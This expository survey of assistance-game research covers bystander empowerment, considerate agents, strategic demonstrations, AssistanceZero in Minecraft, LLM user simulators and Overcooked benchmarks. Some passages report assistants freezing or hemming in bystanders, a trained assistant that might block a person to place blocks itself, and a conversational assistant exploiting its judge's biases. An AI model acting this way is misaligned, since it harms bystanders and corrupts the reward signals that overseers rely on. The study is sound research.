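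The middling rates are hard to interpret because the definition counts any positive D as disempowerment, however small. If the experiments applied no stricter threshold, an assistant that affected the bystander only through random variation would still count as disempowering him in about half the layouts. The 96 per cent rate is clear evidence of harm, while 27 and 31 per cent suggest that the empowerment-maximising assistant usually left him no worse off than a random one would. The rates don't estimate how common the problem is in shared spaces generally, because the generator searched for layouts where boxes hem in the user at the start.

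The measurement also differs from the definition. The suite estimates the bystander's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. This estimate therefore reflects the position the assistant has left him in, but not how the trained assistant would respond to his next move.

### How the assistants got in the way

Yang and colleagues looked at sample runs from the worst-affected layouts and found a different kind of obstruction at each level of capability.

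- The assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximised empowerment but not with goal inference.
- The assistant that could also pull built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.
- The assistant that could move any box left a bystander boxed into the corner where he started, because the user's goal never appeared there. Goal inference made this worse, since an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment at least counts the corner as somewhere she might go.
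- The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever he tried to move near the user.

The bystander in the corner lost nothing he had at the start, but he counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the same behaviour would count as harmless. The choice of reference therefore also determines whether a helper owes bystanders any help.

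Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because it treats his movements as noise, which freezing removes. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculates the user's options assuming the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for his movements. They did not test this hypothesis. According to an appendix, the goal-inference assistant can observe the user's goal, which would leave it little to infer. A simpler explanation is that a frozen bystander can't step into the user's path, and the objective doesn't penalise freezing him. The random reference assistant can presumably freeze him too, which would lower the baseline and might explain part of the fall to 27 per cent.

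### Counting the bystander's options too

Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by maximising J_U + J_B, the *joint empowerment* of the two people. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, where each person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising joint empowerment instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose and the user's fell, both significantly (p < 0.001).

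The box example shows why the user loses. If the bystander's empowerment has weight λ, moving the box is worth 0.74 − 1.58λ to the robot, so it leaves the box alone when λ is above 0.47. With equal weights, the bystander keeps his three cells and the user stays stuck. At λ = 0.4, the robot moves the box, so the user is freed and the bystander loses those cells. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and acknowledge that no ground truth determines whom to prioritise. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

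### Penalising side effects or weighing other people's rewards

An older approach penalises the robot for changing the environment. Two well-known versions measure the change by its effect on the robot's own abilities. *Relative reachability* penalises a loss of states that the robot can reach, and *attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue other rewards. If a robot locks the kitchen door and keeps the key, its flatmate can't make dinner, but neither penalty is likely to be large because the robot can still go everywhere.

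Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on other people instead. The robot receives α₁ times its own reward at every step and, when it finishes in state s, an additional

γ × α₂ × F(s)

where F summarises the returns that others can expect from s onwards. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called *caring coefficients*. F can be the average of those returns, the worst of them, or an average that gives no credit for making anyone better off than at the start. This last version is the closest to a side-effect penalty.

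The three can lead to different behaviour. Suppose three flatmates live at positions 0, 1 and 10 along a hallway. Each will later need a toolbox that is now at position 4, and each step they take to fetch it lowers their reward by 1.

| Where the robot leaves the toolbox | Average | Worst | Average without credit for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −3.33 | −9 | −5.33 |
| Position 4, where it was | −4.33 | −6 | −4.33 |
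| Position 5 | −4.67 | −5 | −5 |

The average favours the two neighbours, the worst case favours the flatmate at the far end, and the third rule leaves the toolbox alone.

In one of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, two agents need the same key to make a box. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it once α₂, the weight on the second agent's reward, is above 1/90 (with α₁, the weight on its own reward, set to 1). When α₂ is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score by another 8 and raises the second's by 8. A weight just above 1/90 is therefore enough for the full improvement in the total, from −147 to −58. However, the second agent followed a fixed policy, and the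 first was given the second's true reward.

A robot may never finish if it expects the extra term to be bad, because that term arrives only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the robot will finish if finishing is always possible, every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. They leave open how the robot would get realistic estimates of other people's returns. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids this question by using the robot's own rewards to estimate the other agent's, which works only to the extent that their rewards are similar. For example, a kitchen robot that nuts don't harm would see no reason to avoid leaving traces of them on the worktop, even if a person in the house were allergic.

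*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version that counts the tasks other people could still start, weighted by how likely they are to attempt them. This would give a robot cook in a student kitchen a reason to leave some milk for others. This version doesn't require knowing how much anyone values a task.

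Protecting one bystander can also restrict another. In a further example from both papers, Alice loses 20 whenever someone walks through her garden. The robot walks round it at α₂ = 1. At α₂ = 10, it also accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces Bob to walk round too. If Bob's walk is the only remaining threat to the flowers, the fence is worthwhile once 20α₂ exceeds 50 plus Bob's extra steps. But Alice could get her fence even at α₂ = 1 if she convinced the robot that she loses 100 when someone tramples her flower bed.

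### Why people may exaggerate

A *multi-principal assistance game* extends the assistance game to several people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person. Each person cares only about her own reward, so this is no longer a common-payoff game, and a person can gain by misleading the robot.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in the later paper *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, show how this defeats a standard method. A robot that pools N people's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning ends up matching the average of what they demonstrated. The best demonstration for someone who knows this is as close as possible to

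N × (what she wants the robot to do) − (sum of the others' demonstrations)

Suppose Alice wants six of every ten drinks to be coffee and Bob wants four. If both are honest, the robot makes five. If only Alice is strategic, she demonstrates 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 and gets her six. If both are strategic, Alice demonstrates ten and Bob none. The robot makes five again, but its estimates of both their preferences are far off.

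Finding such a demonstration takes little computation, because it reduces to a constrained least-squares problem. Whether it benefits the person giving it depends on what the other people value. In a grid experiment with three features, a person who valued the first two did best by being honest when the other person valued only the first, but gained by misleading the robot when the other valued only the third. Fickinger and colleagues cite the real case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

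A better way of combining demonstrations would not solve the problem in general. A rule is *straightforward* if each person has a demonstration that is best for her whatever the others do. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that, when demonstrations have no consequences of their own, the only straightforward rules are those that allow just two outcomes, those that let one person choose, and random mixtures of these. One such mixture is to copy a person picked at random, which may be acceptable for choosing music but never finds a compromise.

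The theorem assumes that people could have almost any preferences. If three people disagree only about the number of coffees, and each prefers numbers closer to her ideal, the robot can follow the median demonstration and nobody gains by exaggerating. Charging people for their influence, as auctions do, can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues use neither approach, because rewards in real tasks can have many peaks and their model contains no payments.

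### Making a misleading demonstration expensive

They rely instead on the fact that people often have to live with what they demonstrate. Let β now be the importance of a person's own demonstration to her, relative to what the robot does afterwards. She maximises

β × (reward from her demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behaviour)

If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is always best when β is above M, because a lie loses at least β and gains at most M. For other rewards, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between a person's best reward and her next best. If coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0.9, her own drinks must matter more than ten times as much as the robot's.

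Smaller values of β still help. Suppose three people vote on a drink, ties are broken at random, and one of them values coffee at 0.6, tea at 0.4 and water at 0. If the others vote for tea and water, an honest vote for coffee creates a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her, while voting for tea gets her 0.4. If she also has to drink what she votes for, the honest vote is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and the vote for tea is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This requirement reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can benefit the voter from 1/3 to 1/9, counting all preferences whose values add up to 1.

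This safeguard weakens as the helper becomes more useful. If a robot watches someone make two cups of coffee and then makes a thousand, nearly all the reward comes from the robot's share of the work, so the person gives up little by lying. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

A robot may also learn too little from honest demonstrations. Suppose the coffee drinker lives with someone who values water at 0.6, tea at 0.4 and coffee at 0. Tea has the highest combined value, 0.8, but the robot sees one person choose coffee and the other choose water. If it copies either choice, the pair loses 0.2 every time. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with one perfectly rational person a robot can avoid such losses by watching and then repeating that person's choice, but that with several people the total loss can grow in proportion to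 the number of rounds.

Their remedy is to reward each person only once for each option, so that impatient people work through the options in order of preference and reveal their rankings. The robot then chooses at random, usually giving better odds to highly ranked options. With M options, the best possible total is at most the expected total times a factor that grows like √(M log M). This bound limits the worst case but doesn't ensure a good result in easy cases. In the drinks example, the rule picks tea only about 30 per cent of the time, less often than if the robot chose among the three drinks with equal odds.

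### Learning the values of groups

Instead of looking for one compromise, a helper can learn which groups of people want different things. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people roughly agree on what values such as safety and comfort mean but disagree on their importance. Their method learns one reward function for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each group:

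reward for group g = sum over values v of (g's weight on v) × (reward for v)

The learner shows people pairs of behaviours and asks which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, updates the rewards and weights, and repeats. It also trains a policy for each group and asks about behaviour those policies produce.

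In a simulated firefighting task, 15 agents had five different ways of weighing professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The method sorted them into four groups in eight runs out of ten and five groups in the other two. Agents differed from their group on about 3 per cent of the test comparisons, compared with 8 per cent for an earlier method. In a driving task, the method sorted 28 agents with 14 different sets of weights into four to six groups, and agents differed from their group on 9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 11 per cent for the earlier method. It was less successful at learning what comfort meant, misjudging about a quarter of the comfort comparisons.

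All of these agents were simulated, and none tried to mislead the learner. Real people would face no penalty for any answer they gave, so Gibbard's theorem would apply if the robot had to settle on one outcome. Separate policies remove part of the incentive to mislead the robot when it can serve each group separately, but not when the groups share a thermostat. Separate policies also don't protect bystanders. In the driving task, safety includes respect for pedestrians, so a passenger who gives safety little weight gets a less careful car.

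### Whose reward counts for how much

Each of these methods needs weights, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A softmax chooser makes the same choices if all her rewards double and β halves, so a robot can't tell from her choices whether she cares more or chooses more carefully. Fickinger and colleagues' voting example puts everyone on one scale by making each person's rewards add up to 1, which treats someone desperate for a drink the same as someone barely thirsty. Alamdari and colleagues say that caring coefficients could correct for different scales, but acknowledge that suitable values may be hard to find.

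Their 2024 paper suggests a *generalised Gini* rule, which gives more weight to people with lower expected returns, or a vote within each group. Each reflects a view about fairness, and a designer still has to choose between them. Carichon and colleagues recommend considering Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and using well-defined metrics to pick among them. In the drinks example, coffee, tea and water are all Pareto-optimal. If the coffee drinker owns the robot and her reward counts w times as much as her flatmate's, the robot serves coffee when w is above 2, water when it is below 0.5, and tea in between. The robot can't learn the right value of w from anything the two of them do, and the owner has a reason to prefer a high one.

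## Training helpers in large environments

The helpers in the previous sections mostly chose among a few drinks, recipes or routes. In a larger task, even after a designer has settled what the helper should maximise, it is hard to find a policy that does so, because the helper has to plan over its possible beliefs as well as the states of the world, while the person adapts to what it does. The coordinator in the assistance game deals with this by giving the person a rule for every θ, but with only ten drinks in the kitchen it had to compare 177,147 joint instructions at each step.

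### Working out the person's best reply

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a planner can skip nearly all of these instructions. A robot's plan consists of its next action and a further plan for each action the person might take in response. The person knows θ and sees the state, so for any given plan she can work out which action leads to the best result. The planner can do the same calculation once for each θ, instead of searching through every rule she could follow.

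In the prize game, for example, the helper has four plans. If it follows her step, her best move is towards the prize, and they get 1.2. If it goes the opposite way from her, her best move is away from the prize, and they get 1. If it always goes left or always goes right, she steps towards the prize, and they get 0.7 on average. The planner finds the best plan without considering rules for her such as "always step left".

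In general, suppose a plan starts with the robot action a_R and continues with the plan v(a_H) if the person does a_H. Its value when her reward parameter is θ is

V(s; θ) = r(s; θ) + γ × max over a_H of Σ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V′(s′; θ)

where the sum is over next states s′ and V′ is the value of the plan v(a_H). The robot chooses the plan with the highest value averaged over its belief. Malik and colleagues prove that this loses nothing, and that it cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |A_H| to the power |Θ|. In the ten-drink kitchen that factor is 59,049, which leaves only the robot's own three moves to compare.

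They tested the update on a cooking task in which a person and a robot each add one ingredient at a time. With two ingredients, the time needed to find the best robot policy was:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

Extra ingredients slowed both versions more than extra recipes did, because every plan must specify what to do after each action the person could take. With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger tasks, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in approximate planners, including one that samples possible futures. With four recipes and four ingredients, this sampling planner averaged a reward of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary version,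 although both varied a good deal.

The update can also handle a person who makes mistakes, if the planner replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the softmax model. But it still assumes that she anticipates how the robot will respond. Simulated cooks who did so got the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time. Cooks who acted as if alone got it about 70 per cent of the time if they were otherwise rational, and about 40 per cent if they were not. (The method in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* needs even less planning, but only works in games where one action can signal the goal.)

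### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The modified update still calculates a value for every θ, so it doesn't work when there are too many to list. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to have this problem. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, using ten block types (one of which is air). Only the person sees a blueprint of the house. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

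The obvious method to try is model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns without learning to predict the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden it learned to build almost nothing. An assistant whose blocks are right 40 per cent of the time loses 0.2 points per block on average, so early in training it scores better if it stops building. It then gets little feedback about which blocks would have been right. The person's successes and mistakes also add noise to the shared reward.

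PPO improved somewhat when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right block type. They point out that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, so it can calculate the result of any move. An assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. Its network therefore takes in everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

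- which actions the assistant should consider;
- how much reward the pair can still expect;
- what the person will do next;
- which block type belongs in each cell of the finished house.

The last of these makes it possible to handle 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The network predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells instead of one probability for each house. These separate probabilities can't represent a belief such as "the roof is either all wood or all stone", but they are enough to value a move because the reward is added up block by block. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 in some cell and air 0.3, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

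To choose an action, the assistant

1. picks a promising action to explore, favouring those with high estimated returns, those the network recommends and those it has tried least;
2. samples a reply from the network's prediction of the person;
3. works out the next state and estimates the reward, averaged over the possible houses;
4. repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not explored, and asks the network how much reward to expect from there;
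5. uses the result to update its estimates for all the actions that led there.

The search runs this simulation 100 times for each decision during training, then favours the actions it explored most. The network updates its prediction of the house after each simulated reply, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting to see what the person does.

The network learns from the games it plays. It adjusts its recommended actions towards those the search favoured, and its other predictions towards what actually happened. The simulator stores the blueprint, which shows after each game which blocks were right. A further term in the training objective stops the network from changing its guesses too quickly, because it otherwise overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. In one comparison, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25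 to 18 per cent. An assistant with no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training set. A model trained to imitate human players took the person's place.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
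| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search used only in training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The search improves what the network learns, and the network can then act without it, so the advantage does not come from extra computation during play (last row). The advantage also does not seem to come just from learning to predict the house, because adding a similar prediction task to the best version of PPO lowered its result from 7.2 per cent to 2.8.

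### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained in simulation learns to help the simulated players it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared several ways of simulating a player. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people playing alone, so lower is better.

| Simulated person | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
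|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising players built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model runs a tree search that starts from the imitator's policy, and the researchers tuned it to build at about the human pace.

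They then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward-maximising players did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best overall, although piKL predicts individual actions slightly less well than the imitator. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that the model that best predicts what people do is not always the best for inferring what they want.

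### Comparisons with imitation and with real people

Developers train most chatbots first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Laidlaw and colleagues built the nearest Minecraft equivalents of these two stages. One assistant learned to predict the player's next action from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint. Another started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The piKL player needed 245 building actions alone, 240 with the first assistant and 241 with the second. With AssistanceZero, it needed 179, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house.

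This comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, which trained for about 8 million simulated steps, while the imitator trained on recordings of an expert assistant from only nine games. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitator, so careless tuning doesn't explain the gap, but more recordings might have helped. They also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage that usually follows imitation in chatbot training. It would have required people to rate single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more useful than a step up.

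In a later study, sixteen people each built a house once for practice and then rebuilt it four times, in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built the walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It treated the broken block as evidence about the blueprint, as the theory of assistance games predicts. Nobody had programmed this behaviour or rewarded it separately.

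### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model as a helper, but they did not train one. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of what the user wants. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had done the task. For a programming assistant, θ could include tests the user never sees, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

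Several groups tested parts of this proposal in 2026, and the simulated user again mattered a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as assistants by reinforcement learning over whole conversations. As in the proposal, the judges saw the user's intent but the assistant did not. The simulated user was either a language model instructed to play a user or one first trained on what real users wrote to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the instructed model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58 per cent.

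A larger model improved the simulator trained on real messages but did not make the role-player a better training partner. Realistic users helped most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. They made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

Suh and colleagues also warn that an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of its judge, so they used different judges for testing. In Minecraft the reward depends on the true blueprint, but in a conversation it depends on another model's rating, which the assistant may be able to manipulate. This weakens the claim that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports better results, with less computation, when the reward comes from the simulated user instead of a separate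 judge. But any mistake the simulator makes about what users want then affects both the conversation and the score.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a complete specification and hides parts of it from the assistant, so the researchers know what the assistant should have found out. They train it with simulated users, under different limits on how much it may ask, then test it with real users, measuring both the burden on the user and the quality of the result.

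Training isn't always necessary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* points out that existing solvers for assistance games can't handle goals written in ordinary language. In its method, a language model writes a few guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answer to a possible question to estimate whether it would be useful enough to justify asking, as in the prize game. On a benchmark of household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. However, it looks only one question ahead, and all the users were simulated. Ellis and colleagues trained a helper without simulated users by rewarding empowerment instead of a hidden goal.

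### What an efficient learner can guarantee

None of these experiments shows how close a helper comes to the best possible result. Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi and colleagues prove some guarantees of this kind in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026. In their model, a person and an assistant meet for T rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure success by

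α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

where α is the share of the best result that the pair aims for. If the best pair of policies would have earned 900 and the players earned 500, their regret is 400 for α = 1 and about 69 for α = 0.632.

With N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. Ten drinks, three human actions and ten assistant actions give about 59 million pairs. But once the assistant has fixed its response to each human action, the person can choose her best action, so the problem reduces to choosing the assistant's responses.

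For example, suppose she wants one of six drinks and has two buttons. The robot answers each button by bringing one of three trays:

- coffee, tea and cocoa;
- milk, juice and water;
- tea, cocoa, milk and juice.

The reward is 1 if her drink is on the tray. A robot that starts with the largest tray covers four drinks, and adding either of the others brings the total to only five. The two smaller trays together would have covered all six. Each tray adds less when the robot already offers others, a property called *submodularity*. Efficient methods can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best result in problems of this kind, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use one of them.

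An efficient learner probably cannot guarantee more. Choosing a given number of trays to cover as many drinks as possible is the *maximum coverage* problem, and earlier work proved that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a better guarantee would imply RP = NP. This would mean that a fast randomised algorithm exists for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe. The limit applies to the worst case, however, and with two buttons and three trays a designer can try all nine combinations.

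The person and the assistant also have to learn separately. In the proposed method, the person works out a good pair of policies and changes it as rarely as possible, while the assistant keeps adjusting its response to each of her actions. Their regret for α = 1 − 1/e then grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If they agree on a code beforehand, she can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, and the regret grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

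These guarantees rest on assumptions that hold for few real helpers. The assistant sees its reward after every round, which it never does in the original assistance game. The person has to follow a fairly elaborate algorithm. Each round is a single exchange, so the theory doesn't cover a long task such as building a house.

The person's preferences may change between rounds, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can react to what the players do, no learning method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With three drinks and two signals, some fixed code would always have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But because the person and the assistant randomise independently, there is always a drink that the assistant gets right at most half the time. If an adversary picks such a drink in every round, they score on average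 at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed code. Real preferences do not usually change in such an adversarial way, but the result rules out a general guarantee for a helper whose behaviour changes what people want.

### Choosing a method

A designer can first check whether the task is hard because the goal is hidden, by showing the helper the goal and training it with plain reinforcement learning. If the helper still fails, a better model of the user won't help. If it succeeds, as PPO did in Minecraft, plain reinforcement learning may be enough whenever the user can state the full goal.

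When the goal has to stay hidden, exact planning with the modified update is the best choice if the designer can list the goals and the person has only a few actions. It finds the best policy for the given model, and the designer can inspect the helper's belief at every step. The sampling version handles larger tasks but still needs a list of goals.

Search with a learned model suits tasks with too many goals to list. It requires a simulator, a large set of realistic example goals and some recordings of real people (18 games were enough in Minecraft). It also helps if the reward is a sum over separate parts of the goal, such as the blocks in a Minecraft building. Conversations rarely have such a reward, so it is unclear how well AssistanceZero's way of representing goals would work for them.

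PPO's failure when the blueprint was hidden probably matters less for language models. PPO had to learn from scratch how people build, while a language model already knows a good deal about what people tend to want before reinforcement learning begins. Plain reinforcement learning with simulated users trained on real messages is therefore a reasonable starting point for a conversational assistant, and the designer should work on the simulated users before trying a more elaborate planner.

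## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

A helper's score depends on both the helper and the test, so a tester has to settle several questions before comparing scores.

- Who is the partner? It may be a copy of the helper, an agent from a separate training run, a scripted program, a model of a person, or a person.
- Does the helper know the goal, and can the goal change during a run?
- Do the partner's interests conflict with the helper's?
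- Whose rewards count towards the score?
- What would the result have been with no helper, or with a very simple one?

### Partners the helper has not met

Programs that train against copies of themselves can beat human experts at games such as Go. This training works less well when the players share a reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the zero-sum game, an agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, it plans for 8 and gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

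*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* introduced Overcooked-AI to test whether training with a model of people helps an agent cooperate with them. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The five kitchen layouts cause different problems, such as narrow passages or a counter that neither cook can cross. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves (*self-play*) or with a small population of other agents. Another trained with a model that learned to imitate people from recordings of about 16 games per layout.

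Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

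The evidence from real people is weaker than those p-values suggest. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 runs, many of them because people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative runs included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, so the scores partly measure how well the people adapted.

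### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits

Later work changed the explanation for these failures. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, paired agents from ten separate training runs. They then repeated the training with one change. They collected situations that arose when different agents played together, and started each agent's practice games from those situations. Each agent still practised only with itself. The average scores were:

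| Layout | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, other agents | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the drop in score with other agents therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate left in an unusual place. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. Their claim that the gap nearly closes in every layout is a little strong, since agents still lost about a quarter of their score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The practice situations also came from the same group of agents later used as test partners, and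 no people took part.

OvercookedV2, a replacement for the Overcooked benchmark, adds recipes that only one cook may be able to see. Agents trained in self-play develop private codes, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners can't interpret. In one layout, self-play agents scored 194 with the partners they trained with and −30 with others. The highest score with unfamiliar partners was 112 in one of the six new layouts, and no method scored above 62 in the other five.

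*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the original layouts have a single fixed recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about its partner's position. A good score there doesn't show that an agent can discover what someone wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with tomatoes where a person wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a varied population of partners adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

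### High team reward without teamwork

In some layouts one cook can do all the work, so the team's reward is a poor measure of cooperation. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) counts useful hand-overs instead. A hand-over occurs when one cook's action makes the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. It counts as useful if the onion ends up in a served soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

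One study tested four agents designed for unfamiliar partners, pairing them with 36 students and with simulated partners. In the Forced Coordination layout, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the correlation between reward and useful hand-overs was 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can finish a soup alone, it was 0.19. With a simulated human in Counter Circuit, an agent called MEP earned a reward of 140 with about one useful hand-over per game, while one called COLE earned 100 with 7.5. When paired with students, the agents ignored 70 to 98 per cent of the opportunities to cooperate that the student created in Counter Circuit, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination.

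Some of those ignored opportunities may not have been offers, because the measure counts any onion left on the counter, even one the person just wanted out of the way. More hand-overs also aren't always better for the person. Biswas and colleagues found that rewarding agents for useful hand-overs increased them without reducing the task reward, but this doesn't show that anyone preferred the result.

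One remedy is to test only where cooperation is necessary. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses layouts where independent routines can't score well, with teams of two and three. A fast agent could also raise the score while ignoring its partner. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agents can act ten times a second while people manage three or four actions, so the experimenters slowed the agents down.

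### Goals that are hidden and change

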